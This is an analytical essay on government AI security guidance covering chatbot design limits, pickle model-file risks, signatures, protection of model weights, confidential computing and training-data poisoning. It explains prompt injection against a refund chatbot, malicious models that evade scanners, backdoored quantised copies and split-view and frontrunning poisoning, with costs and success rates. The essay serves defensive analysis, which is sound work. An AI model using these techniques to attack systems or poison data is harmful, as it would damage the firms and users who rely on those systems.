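The longest guideline is about designing for security as well as functionality and performance. It opens with "You are confident that the task at hand is most appropriately addressed using AI". A firm that uses another company's model through an API should examine that company's security before signing up. Conversations leave the firm's control when they go to the API, so the firm should also limit what they contain, for example by removing card numbers. The agencies suggest making users log in and confirm before the system sends anything potentially sensitive.

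If an AI component can trigger actions, developers should restrict which ones. For example, a shop can let its chatbot only request refunds and have ordinary code decide whether to issue them. The code checks that the order belongs to the logged-in shopper, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the amount is at most £50. It sends larger requests to a member of staff. An attacker who gains complete control of the model then still can't get more than £50 per order. This is safer than writing "never refund more than £50" in the system prompt, because a prompt injection may cause the model to ignore that instruction. Sotiropoulos similarly sorts actions by impact. Staff can cancel a chatbot's low-impact actions afterwards, but they must approve actions with high legal or reputational risk in advance.

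The same guideline tells developers to treat third-party models as untrusted code. Suppose the firm, which never receives the main model's files, downloads a small open model to find the most relevant help page for each question. The numbers that make up such a model are often saved with pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python follows them as it loads the file. The instructions can call almost any function, including one that runs commands on the computer. An attacker can add a command that copies the passwords stored on the machine, and the firm will run it just by loading the file.

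SafeTensors, one safer format, stores only a model's weights, so there is no code to run. But *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that about 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, still contained pickle files in March 2025. The paper also examined the two usual defences. Scanners look for functions known to be dangerous, and the researchers built two malicious models that got past leading scanners. PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, has a restricted loader that allows only functions on a short approved list. This loader would have refused at least one model in 15.4% of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories they checked. Some other libraries switch it off so that their models will load, which leaves users with the scanner and their own judgement.

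Kellas and colleagues built a loader that uses a library's source code to work out which functions its models legitimately need. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test set and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't help a firm that needs one of the harmless models the loader can't load.

The agencies were right to ask for isolation as well as scanning. Isolation, or sandboxing, means opening a model file in an environment that has no passwords, no customer data and no route to the rest of the network. If the scanner misses a malicious file, the file can steal little. Isolation protects only the computer, though, and a model with poisoned weights gives the same bad answers wherever it runs.

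Under the last design guideline, developers choosing a model should consider how complex it is, what data it was trained on and how easily they can explain its outputs. The agencies note that simpler models may have advantages. For example, an online retailer might find that half of all shoppers ask where their parcel is. A small classifier and a database lookup can answer that question without a language model, which rules out prompt injection.

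### Secure development

The agencies ask developers to hold AI suppliers to the standards they already apply to other software. This is hard for a small firm, which has little power to negotiate with the few large model companies it can buy from. If a supplier cannot meet the standards, the agencies allow the firm to follow its existing risk management policy, which may mean accepting the risk and recording why. The firm can also change supplier. In one example from Sotiropoulos, a chatbot's developers move to a new model provider because the old one refused to put terms on encryption, data retention and retraining into the contract.

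The guidelines ask developers to be ready to switch to an alternative for any system they can't do without. Sotiropoulos suggests a second model provider that they have already connected, or scripted replies if they have none. A second model may respond differently to the same system prompt, so developers have to test it in advance.

The agencies also recommend two tools for keeping track of components. SLSA is a set of levels for how well a maker documents and protects its software build process, and a software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that neither shows how the software reached the user. Sotiropoulos adds that SBOMs cover software libraries but not models or datasets, and that equivalents for machine learning are still emerging.

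Next, developers should identify, track and protect their assets, which in an AI system include prompts, user feedback and logs as well as models and data. The firm's most valuable AI assets may be its system prompt and test conversations. It should keep both under version control, which records who changed what and lets the firm restore an earlier version.

Under the documentation guideline, developers should document their data, models and prompts, including where the training data came from, what the system is for, how it might fail and how long they keep data. The firm can fully document its own prompts and help pages, but for the model's training data it can only repeat what the model company has published.

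The fourth development guideline concerns technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The agencies expect AI developers to have a lot of it, because developers work in rapid cycles and lack well-established protocols. For example, if the firm corrects the model's odd habits with a dozen special instructions in the system prompt, those instructions may stop working when the model company retires that model. The agencies ask developers to track such shortcuts and plan for their consequences, not to avoid them altogether. Organisations can also have to deal with old debt all at once. *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), from the British agency NCSC, told them to get ready for a wave of patches that would address decades of it.

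### What hashes and signatures prove

The documentation should include cryptographic hashes or signatures. In a deployment guideline, the agencies also ask developers to compute and share them for model files and datasets "as soon as the model is trained". Recipients can then check that they have the right model.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. A toy hash for the junk filter could add up the digits of its two weights. The weights 2.1 and −1.4 give 2 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 8. If an attacker changes 2.1 to 0.6, the sum becomes 11, and anyone who compares it with the developer's published 8 will notice. But an attacker could fool this hash by changing 2.1 to 1.2, which leaves the sum at 8. Cryptographers design real hash functions, such as SHA-256, so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and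 changing one weight gives a completely different result.

A matching hash is strong evidence that two files are identical, but it doesn't show where either file came from. An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the model and its published hash.

A signature solves this problem with a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. The publisher computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file. Only the private key can produce a signature that passes this check, so a valid signature shows that the key's holder signed exactly this file. *Sentry* (2025) explains that this lets users verify that nobody tampered with the file on its way to them. If a thief has the private key, a valid signature no longer proves any of this, which is why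 the agencies call good key management essential.

Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a model is safe. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and then signs it, the signature is still valid. A hash computed right after training reveals only later tampering.

Many users also run a quantised copy of the model, which stores the weights less precisely to save space, instead of the file the model company signed. Often a third party made the copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular repositories of such copies in one common format. None recorded enough about how the publisher made the copy for an outsider to reproduce the file exactly. The publisher can sign the copy, but this does not link it to the original, so a dishonest publisher could sign a version with a hidden backdoor.

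The problem looks fixable. For four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part. They could then recreate seven of eight files bit for bit. Ordinary software is much further along, with over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a free operating system, passing a comparable test.

A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and settings around a model, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack. Checking is another weak point. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but enforcement at download is still manual, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*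 (2026).

The firm can use hashes to check the small model it downloads, but not the main model, because it uses that one through an API and never receives the weights. For the main model, it can ask the model company for a fixed, dated version and regularly rerun its test conversations to see whether the answers have changed. Unchanged answers are weaker evidence than a matching hash, because the model could still have changed in ways the tests don't cover.

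### Secure deployment

The infrastructure guideline mostly covers ordinary security measures. Developers should control access to their APIs, models, data and training pipelines during both research and live use. The firm would separate its live system from the one its developers experiment on, use invented orders in the experimental system, and give each system its own key to the model company's API.

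The agencies also ask developers to protect the model continuously, against both theft of its weights and copying through queries. They recommend controls on the "query interface", where users send in questions and get answers. One control is to reveal less in each answer. If the junk filter shows only its verdict and not its score, the attacker can no longer work out the weights from his two messages. He learns at most that the weight on "prize" is above 1 and that the two weights add up to 1 or less, and countless pairs of numbers meet those conditions.

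Another control is a rate limit. An imitator who wants a million answers but can ask only 60 questions an hour will need almost two years. With 1,000 accounts he needs less than 17 hours, so the developer also has to look for groups of accounts that behave alike. These controls make extraction slower and more expensive but can't fully prevent it, since anyone allowed to use a model can record its answers. The firm has no weights of its own to lose, but attackers could use its chat window to reach the model company's model, and Sotiropoulos recommends rate limits on chatbots for this reason.

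Developers whose systems hold very sensitive data may want a mathematical guarantee of privacy. The agencies mention differential privacy, which adds calculated noise so that results reveal very little about any one person's record. They warn that such guarantees can be difficult or expensive to apply and leave the choice to the developer.

The incident guideline asks developers to plan on the assumption that something will go wrong. If the assistant starts giving out other people's addresses, the firm should already know who switches it off, who tells the shops and which earlier version to restore. It should also keep offline backups and train its responders to handle AI incidents.

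The same guideline includes free audit logs, a standard request in secure by design. The firm would give every shop, including those on the cheapest plan, a record of each refund, the conversation that led to it, and each change to the shop's settings. A shop that discovers £3,000 of false refunds could then find out whether an attacker manipulated the assistant or an employee raised the limit.

Before release, developers should put the system through "appropriate and effective" security tests, including red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The agencies list free testing tools from IBM, Microsoft and others, and ask developers to be clear with users about known limitations.

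The fifth deployment guideline is to make it easy for users to do the right things. Ideally, the most secure setting would be the only one, not just the default. The firm could deliver the assistant with refunds switched off. A shop that turned them on would see a plain statement of which aspects of security it was now responsible for. The agencies discuss this division of responsibility in more detail elsewhere in the document.

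### Secure operation and maintenance

The guidelines ask developers to measure a running system's behaviour closely enough to notice both sudden and gradual changes. If the share of conversations that end in a refund rises from 2% to 6%, the cause could be an attack, a change in the model, or a faulty batch of kettles. The agencies want developers to be able to tell intrusions from "natural data drift", which requires knowing what a normal week looks like.

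Developers should also log inputs, such as prompts, as far as privacy law allows, so that they can investigate misuse. The firm needs to log the text its assistant retrieves as well as what shoppers type, because otherwise the logs won't include an instruction that an attacker hid in a product review. Such logs soon fill up with names, addresses and complaints, and in the asset guideline the agencies tell developers to treat logs as sensitive data. The agencies set no retention period, so the firm has to decide how long to keep the logs. Deleting them after a week protects shoppers but leaves no record of an attack discovered a month later.

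A developer can change how an AI system behaves without touching its code, by changing the model, the data or the prompt. In the guideline on updates, the agencies therefore suggest treating major changes of this kind like new versions. For example, if someone at the firm adds "be generous with unhappy customers" to the system prompt, the assistant may start approving refunds it used to refuse. The agencies don't define "major", but this change probably qualifies, so the firm should give the new prompt a version number, rerun its tests, tell the shops and keep the old prompt ready.

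The agencies want automated updates by default, but they also want users to have time to evaluate model changes, for example through preview access. These two requests can conflict. A security fix to a software library rarely changes what the assistant writes, so the firm can install it everywhere at once. A new model might change every answer, so the firm could let shops try it for a month before making it the default, but the old model's weaknesses would remain during that month.

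The last guideline is to collect and share lessons. Developers should join information-sharing groups, publish bulletins about flaws and give researchers permission to look for them. A developer can give permission only for its own software, so a researcher who wants to attack an underlying model made by another company also needs that company's consent.

### What an auditor could check

The agencies offered the guidelines as advice, not as a test. But a shop thinking of buying the assistant may want to know whether the firm follows them, and some are much easier to check than others.

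In the table below, "yes" means an auditor could establish the main facts by inspecting or testing something. "Partly" means the auditor could confirm that the firm did the work but would have to judge whether it was good enough. "Hardly" means the guideline mainly describes what people know or think. Most guidelines mix several requests, so sorting them required judgement.

| Guideline | What an auditor could look at in the firm | Verifiable? |
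|---|---|---|
| Raise staff awareness of threats and risks | Attendance records, but not what staff understood | Hardly |
| Model the threats to the system | A dated threat model | Partly |
| Design for security as well as functionality and performance | Whether the refund code refuses £51 | Yes |
| Consider security when selecting the model | Notes on the choice, if the firm kept any | Hardly |
| Secure the supply chain | Supplier reviews, contract terms, a trial of the backup model | Partly |
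| Identify, track and protect assets | The inventory, the change history, a trial restoration | Yes |
| Document data, models and prompts | The documents, and whether the hashes match the files | Yes |
| Manage technical debt | A list of known shortcuts, if there is one | Hardly |
| Secure the infrastructure | Who can reach the live data, and with which keys | Yes |
| Protect the model continuously | Whether the rate limit stops a flood of test questions | Yes |
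| Develop incident management procedures | The plan, the offline backups, the price of the logs | Yes |
| Release AI responsibly | Test reports that predate the release | Partly |
| Make it easy for users to do the right things | The settings on a new installation | Yes |
| Monitor the system's behaviour | Whether a sudden rise in test refunds sets off an alert | Yes |
| Monitor the system's inputs | Whether a test message appears in the log | Yes |
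| Follow a secure by design approach to updates | Version numbers, previews, automatic updates | Yes |
| Collect and share lessons learned | A public way to report flaws, past bulletins | Partly |

On this reading, an auditor could check ten of the 17 guidelines fairly directly, four in part, and three hardly at all. The wording makes them look harder to check than that, because many of the verbs describe states of mind, such as "You understand", "You recognise" and "You are confident". A firm that is confident it needs AI satisfies the last of these even if it is wrong.

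The guidelines also set no pass-or-fail standard for the items marked "yes" in the table. The auditor can establish that the firm's refund limit is £50, but the guidelines call only for "appropriate restrictions". A competitor with a limit of £5,000 could claim to follow the same guideline, and the text gives no basis for deciding whether it does.

Guidance that describes outcomes and leaves the method open lasts longer, because techniques change quickly. If the agencies had required a particular pickle scanner in 2023, firms could now comply with a tool that researchers have since learned to evade, while the advice to isolate untrusted files still holds. General wording also covers more kinds of system. NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, a related British document, follows a generic workflow so that it applies to any type of data, algorithm or setting, though it does not specifically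 cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

Open wording also suits firms of different sizes. Sotiropoulos tells large companies to use a formal risk management framework, while a small team can describe its risk assessments on an internal wiki page. A fixed rule would probably be too demanding for the small team or too lax for the large company.

The guidelines set no minimum standard for compliance, so buyers can't use them alone to compare suppliers, and a careless supplier can claim to follow them at little risk. The lack of a standard may also matter in law. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that many US laws require "reasonable" or "appropriate" security and that regulators may use the guidelines as a baseline for it. Those regulators would have a useful list of topics but few thresholds, and would have to set the missing thresholds after the fact.

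Setting thresholds is difficult even in a more detailed document. For a company that offers a language model to developers, Sotiropoulos's guide recommends a limit of "X requests per minute per user" and leaves the company to choose X. The guide also leaves methods for verifying compliance to standards bodies and the certification industry. It gives some numbers, but only as examples, and it allows other solutions. In the chatbot example, developers fix critical flaws in third-party components within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and minor ones within 30.

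The lack of numbers is therefore easier to defend than the statements about developers' states of mind, which the agencies could have avoided without giving up any flexibility. The later British code, as Sotiropoulos reproduces it, requires developers to assess and document the problem they want to solve and the security risks, rather than to be confident that they need AI. The firm can still decide that its assistant needs a language model, but it has to write down why, and an auditor can ask to read the explanation.

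## What the 2024 guidance asks of organisations that host AI

The 2023 guidelines are for developers building an AI system, while the 2024 deployment guidance is for other organisations that run one. In a press release, the NSA (2024) said it intended the guidance for owners of national security systems and for defence contractors, but that anyone bringing AI into a managed environment could apply it. Some of the controls suit a defence contractor better than an ordinary business.

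### Who the guidance leaves out

The NSA intended the guidance for organisations that run AI on their own premises or in a private cloud, and it excluded those that only use AI that others deploy. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a company that installs a model on rented public cloud servers. Most of the advice should apply because the company deploys the system itself, but the company can't inspect the hardware or the building.

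Most organisations are probably in the excluded group, since staff can use a chatbot or the AI features in office software without their employer running a server. "Engaging with Artificial Intelligence", from January 2024, is for these organisations. It describes the main threats and lists questions for organisations to ask themselves, including whether users need a second login check, who has privileged access to the AI system, whether the organisation can try the system out first, whether staff understand its limits, and what they will do if it goes wrong. A law firm can answer these without seeing the model. The NSA also cited the document for strong login checks and for backups that nobody can alter.

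Neither document quite fits small organisations. A dental practice with six staff and a chatbot subscription doesn't run its own AI system and is smaller than the organisations the Australian Signals Directorate had in mind, but most of the questions would still be useful to it.

### Securing the environment

The deployment guidance has three parts. The first is about the computers, networks and people around the AI system, the second about the system itself, and the third about running it from day to day.

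A hospital might license a language model with 70 billion parameters (weights) to summarise patient records. The vendor delivers the weights, and the hospital trains them further on its own letters and runs the resulting model on its own servers.

The hospital should first make the person accountable for its cybersecurity accountable for the AI system too. Otherwise a research department might run the model on a server that the IT department has never checked. The hospital should also require the developer to provide a threat model. If the developer warns that the model may follow instructions hidden in a document, the hospital knows that referral letters from outside are a risk. A hospital that downloads a free model may find no threat model and nobody to ask for one. A buyer has more leverage, and the agencies advise considering security needs when drawing up contracts.

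Much of the rest of this part is standard practice, such as firewalls that admit only approved traffic, encrypted connections and timely patches, including those for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. The agencies also recommend "zero trust", which means designing a network as if an intruder is already inside. The model's server would then have to prove its identity to the records database for every request, even though both are in the same building.

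### Protecting the system before and during use

The agencies warn deployers not to run a new model in their main environment right away. The hospital should first inspect it in a separate secure zone, using approved scanners for malicious code "if and when available". That caveat is sensible, since researchers have built malicious models that get past leading scanners. The hospital can also use the zone to test the model on invented patient records before giving it access to real ones.

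The hospital should keep a hash and an encrypted copy of every release where nobody can tamper with them. If an update starts leaving allergies out of summaries, staff can return to the last good version. The agencies want this rollback automated. But rollback works only if the older version was sound. If an attacker poisoned the training letters a year ago, every copy since may have the same fault.

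The agencies want logs of inputs, outputs, errors and "intermediate states", a term they don't define. Taken literally, it could mean the numbers that pass between a model's layers. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers that each pass on 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, that is about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a 1,000-token letter. Few organisations would store that much. A more practical reading is that they should log the steps between input and output, such as which records the system retrieved and which other programs it called.

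### Operating and maintaining it

Under the third part, outside experts should audit the system and attack it in a penetration test before it goes live, because the hospital's own team may have missed weaknesses. Administrators should use a second login check and a computer reserved for administrative work, so that a malicious email attachment opened on an office laptop does not give an attacker control of the model.

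When the hospital moves to a new version of the model, it should fully evaluate its accuracy, performance and security before redeploying. The results have to be "within acceptable limits", which the hospital sets itself. Suppose it tests both versions on 500 old letters with summaries that doctors have checked. The old model omits an allergy from three summaries and the new one from nine, but the new one is better at everything else. If the hospital had already set a limit of five such omissions, it would reject the update, but without a limit the decision may depend on how much the staff like the new version.

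Two other requests in this part can conflict. Backups, especially of logs, should be unchangeable, but models and keys that a process no longer needs should be deleted beyond recovery. The hospital can meet both requests by encrypting each archived model with a separate key and destroying that key when the model is no longer needed. The copy stays in place, but nobody can read it. Losing a key by accident would also make the model unreadable, so the keys need backups too.

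### The links to the Cybersecurity Performance Goals

For many of its controls, the guidance refers readers to CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)*, a more general baseline of voluntary practices for businesses and infrastructure operators of every size. There were 38 goals when the deployment guidance came out, and the NSA and its partners cite 15 of them by code.

The codes supply some of the detail that the guidance lacks. For example, the agencies only ask deployers to educate their users, but the goal they cite calls for training at least once a year, and within 10 days for new employees. The goal on backups calls for at least one backup a year and a yearly test.

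Some codes fit less well. The agencies cite goal 2.E for two-person control over model weights, but that goal is for administrators to use separate accounts for administrative and everyday work. Goal 2.F is about keeping an intruder in the office network away from industrial machinery, but the agencies apply it to the boundary around an AI system. None of the advice on validating models has a code. The guidance recommends outside penetration tests without citing goal 1.F, which makes the same recommendation.

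The codes have also gone out of date. CISA's *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2025), the second version, renumbered the goals in December 2025.

| Control in the 2024 guidance | Code cited | What that goal asked for | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person accountable for all cybersecurity, including AI | 1.B | A single accountable leader | 1.A |
| Two-person control over weights | 2.E | Separate accounts for administrators | 3.G |
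| A protected boundary around the AI system | 2.F | No connections to industrial networks unless explicitly allowed | 3.I |
| Encryption of stored weights | 2.L | No sensitive data in plaintext | 3.K |
| Logs of inputs and outputs | 2.T | Collection of security logs | 3.Q |
| Monitoring for abnormal behaviour | 3.A | Detection of relevant threats | Merged into 4.B |

Of the 15 codes, five now belong to different goals from the ones the agencies meant, and ten no longer exist. A reader who looks up 3.A for advice on monitoring an AI system will find advice on changing default passwords. CISA's new document has a conversion table, so this is a nuisance rather than a serious fault, but it is a drawback of linking a fixed document to one that changes.

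The second version of CISA's goals includes none specifically about AI. CISA calls the goals "a floor" and gives zero trust as an example of a measure too demanding to include, because many small organisations would struggle with it. The deployment guidance recommends zero trust, so it sets a higher standard than the goals do.

### Protecting the weights

The most distinctive advice concerns the model weights, which the NSA calls "the essence of the AI system". The hospital has to protect them because the vendor's business depends on keeping them secret and because, after the extra training, they may reveal something about patients. An organisation that runs an unmodified public model doesn't need to keep the weights secret, since anyone can download them, but it still has to prevent tampering. The guidance doesn't distinguish between these cases, but it tells readers to adapt the advice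 to their own situation.

The agencies recommend limiting access to the model's weights to a few privileged users under two-person control and two-person integrity. Roughly, this means nobody handles the weights alone, and each person present knows enough to notice if the other does something wrong. At the hospital, one administrator might request a copy and a second approve it before the system unlocks the file for an hour. A bribed or careless employee then can't take the model without help.

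This leaves a gap, because the server also has to read the weights whenever it restarts. If two people had to approve every restart, a power cut at 3 a.m. would keep the system down until both responded. But if the server can read the weights unattended, an intruder who takes over the server probably can too.

Organisations should also encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally so that the most important ones never leave it. In one place, the agencies suggest storing the weights themselves in a protected vault, in a highly restricted part of the network, "or using an HSM". The last option is impractical if it means putting the weights inside the device. HSMs are built for objects about the size of an encryption key, which is typically 32 bytes. The hospital's model takes up 140 gigabytes (70 billion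 parameters at two bytes each), and even a copy compressed to half a byte per parameter would take up 35 gigabytes.

In practice, the advice can be read as keeping only the key in the hardware security module (HSM). The hospital encrypts the weights with a data key, has the HSM encrypt the data key with a master key that never leaves the device, and stores the encrypted weights on ordinary disks. When the server starts, it proves its identity to the HSM, which decrypts the data key and sends it back. The server then decrypts the 140 gigabytes of weights itself. A thief who steals the disks can't decrypt the weights without the HSM. The agencies recommend the same separation for archived models, so that no single location gives access to both the key and the encrypted model.

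The size of the file also helps the defender. If the hospital's summaries total 40 megabytes a day and its firewall lets the model's server send out at most one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 140 days to copy the weights over the network. A compressed copy would still take 35 days. The guidance doesn't suggest such a cap, but the firewalls and network monitoring it recommends are the natural place to set one.

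### Encryption and integrity

The guidance advises deployers to use cryptographic methods, signatures and checksums to confirm where each file came from and that nobody has changed it. The NSA's example, "encrypt safetensors to protect their integrity and confidentiality", is misleading because encryption keeps a file confidential but doesn't necessarily reveal tampering.

The junk filter from earlier shows why. Its owner could write the weight of 2.1 on "prize" as 21 and encrypt it by adding a secret number, 57, to get 78. An attacker who sees 78 can't tell what the weight is, but if he can edit the file, he can subtract 15 to leave 63. The owner then decrypts this by subtracting 57, gets 6, and loads a weight of 0.6. The attacker has lowered the weight by 1.5 without learning the key, and his messages reach the inbox. Attackers can alter data encrypted with some real ciphers in much the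 same way.

Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding a check value that only someone with the key can compute, so the software rejects a changed file. The agencies' example is correct for this kind of encryption, but they don't specify it. The check value proves only that someone with the secret key produced the file, which at the hospital could be any administrator who can use the key. The vendor's signature adds proof of origin, because hospital staff can check it but can't forge it. The hospital should therefore verify the signature on delivery and sign its own version after the extra training, in addition to encrypting both.

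CISA also used the term "encryption" loosely in its 2025 goals, where encryption is supposed to maintain both confidentiality and integrity. The recommended action is more precise and lists encryption, digital signatures and hashes. The glossary defines encryption only as a way to stop others from reading data.

### Weights in use

Encryption in storage stops helping once the model runs, because a processor can't ordinarily compute with encrypted weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that prompts, answers and weights are then in plaintext in the host's memory. The host operating system or someone with physical access can read them. The 2024 guidance asks for encryption at rest and in transit but doesn't mention encryption in use.

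Hardware for this purpose, called confidential computing, has since become a practical option. The processor runs the model in a sealed environment that the machine's own administrator can't look into. The environment must pass a check called attestation before it receives any secrets. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the check. Each GPU contains a private key from the factory and uses it to sign a report on its own state. A verification service compares this report, and a similar one from the main processor, with known good values. The environment gets the key that decrypts the model only if both reports match.

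This would narrow the gap in two-person control. The hospital's server could restart unattended at 3 a.m., but it would get the key only if its software was unmodified, so an intruder who had tampered with the software would not get the key.

Sources disagree about how much the hardware encrypts. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that NVIDIA's H100 protects neither the GPU's memory nor the links between GPUs, and that the next generation, Blackwell, would protect both. The 2026 benchmark paper also describes weights in Blackwell's memory as encrypted. But *CloakLM* (2026) says they are in plaintext there, and that the hardware only controls who may read them. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, agree that GPU memory stays unencrypted. The plaintext account is more convincing because *CloakLM* gives a reason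 for it. The GPU needs fast access to the weights for every token, and decrypting them each time would be far too slow.

The links between GPUs are less disputed, and they matter for a model of this size. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the hospital would have to split its 140-gigabyte model across at least two of them and send data over an unprotected link. A Blackwell B300 has 288 gigabytes and can hold the whole model, and Blackwell encrypts the links when a model needs several GPUs.

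The slowdown from confidential computing depends mostly on software. NVIDIA measured a 1% to 7.5% drop in throughput on a model with 397 billion parameters. Verma and Drean, whose company sells confidential computing services, found a delay of about 1% per token with software adapted to the hardware. With unadapted software, the delay was about 30% on a busy system and over 100% on one with few simultaneous users. Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed, but every exchange with the main processor has to pass through an encrypted staging area. The choice of software therefore matters for a small hospital with few simultaneous users. Any extra training it does would also be slower, by 18% to 32% in Verma and Drean's tests. Both sources have something to sell, but they agree that the slowdown is small with the right software.

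Model developers have started to use confidential computing. Cohere runs a commercial service on it, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for protecting both user data and model weights.

Confidential computing is most useful when the owner of the weights doesn't trust whoever runs the machine. The vendor in the example might insist on it before sending its model to a hospital. But the machine is in the hospital's building, and confidential computing is weak against physical access. SecurityWeek reported on an attack in which researchers attached a device to a server's hardware and captured data from its memory, which also let them defeat GPU attestation. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. The vendor would therefore still depend on the hospital's locks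 and staff, and on limits to what the model reveals through its ordinary answers.

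## What the 2025 guidance asks about data

The 2025 data guidance covers the data used to train a model and the data a system takes in once it is running. Controls on a server can't correct what a model learned in training, so if someone had tampered with the hospital's training letters, two-person control over the weights would only protect a model that was already faulty. The NSA and its partners recommend ten general practices and then discuss three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift.

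### The ten practices

| Practice | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track where data came from | Record which clinic wrote each training letter, in a log that nobody can edit later |
| Check integrity in storage and transit | Compare hashes before each training run |
| Sign trusted revisions | Have whoever corrects a letter sign the new version |
| Use trusted infrastructure | Train the model in a sealed computing environment |
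| Classify data and control access | Treat each summary as being as confidential as the record behind it |
| Encrypt data | Encrypt letters on disk, on the network and during processing |
| Store data securely | Buy storage devices with certified encryption |
| Use privacy-preserving techniques | Replace patients' names with invented ones before training |
| Delete data securely | Wipe old drives before reusing them |
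| Keep reassessing the risks | Repeat the risk assessment after incidents and when new threats appear |

Most of these measures would apply equally to a payroll database. The advice to encrypt data during processing fills the gap in the 2024 guidance. The uneditable log helps the hospital trace bad data to its source. The log conflicts with the duty to delete, as do the unchangeable backups in the 2024 guidance. However, the hospital could keep the log entries and delete the letters.

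These practices mainly protect data that the hospital already has. They help less with data that was bad when it arrived, which the supply chain guidance covers.

### Split-view poisoning

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Developers download the images themselves, perhaps years after the curator publishes the list. By then some of the domain names have expired. In an attack called split-view poisoning, someone buys an expired domain and replaces the images the curator saw with their own.

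According to the NSA, an attacker can often control enough of a dataset to poison it effectively for about $1,000, and in some cases, such as COYO-700M, for $60. Both figures come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023). They found that, at July 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in COYO-700M, or about 75,000 of its 747 million image-text pairs. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least ten times as many.

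The NSA copied the figures correctly, but $60 is the price of controlling some of the images, and nobody has tested an attack at that price. An attacker who buys a domain can change the images but not their captions, so the attacker needs images whose captions already suit the purpose. For their test, Carlini and colleagues chose 1,000 images with suitable captions from a similar dataset, LAION-400M, on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. They replaced those images in a private copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label in 60% of cases. When the aim was to have a chosen picture flagged as indecent, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The 1,000 images were only 0.00025% of the dataset. The share that $60 buys is 40 times larger, though not necessarily with useful captions.

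The researchers also looked for real attacks of this kind in two datasets and found none. However, they recorded more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

A hash check stops the attack. The curator computes a hash of each image when adding it to the list, and the developer's software discards any download that doesn't match. But the check also discards harmless images that a website has resized or saved in a new format. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online, although the researchers had found no attack on that dataset. The agencies recommend the check without mentioning this drawback. A "perceptual" hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more images, but attackers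 can design images to fool it.

After the researchers warned the curators, six datasets added hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Three datasets that appeared later in 2023 still had no hashes.

### Frontrunning poisoning

Frontrunning poisoning means editing a page just before it is copied, so an attacker may not need to control the page for long. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a full copy of its English edition twice a month, and developers train models on these copies. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before they do permanently contains the vandalism.

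The copying software works through the articles in order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They also found that roughly 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the bad edit. From such figures, they calculated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of articles in the copy.

The NSA wrote that industry analysis had "demonstrated" this figure, which slightly overstates the evidence. The researchers calculated it without editing any articles, and they left out other defences, such as blocking an attacker's address or limiting the rate of edits. They expected these defences to keep a real attacker below 6.5%. On the other hand, they assumed only one attempt per article, and many other languages were easier targets, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

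The agencies suggest that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order or allow time for review before releasing a copy. Either change would help a great deal. The researchers estimate that volunteers would catch 90% of bad edits if the copy were held for a day, compared with 50% if it were held for five minutes. Developers can't make these changes themselves. The agencies tell them to use only copies that a trusted party has verified, but don't name such a party.

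### Freshly crawled pages

Hashes reveal only changes made after they are computed. They can't show whether pages newly collected from the open web, which nobody has vetted, were already poisoned. Ordinary pages also change often, so a change is not suspicious in itself.

The agencies recommend consensus instead. A developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many sites. This approach also discards anything published on only one site, including much of the web's most useful material.

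Reaching many sites may also be easier than it sounds. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines comment sections, where anyone can add text to someone else's page. Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. The researchers added false comments to their own copies of such pages and processed them with the tools that developers use. The comments survived text extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated posting makes feasible. A consensus rule offers little protection against a program that posts the same claim on thousands of sites.

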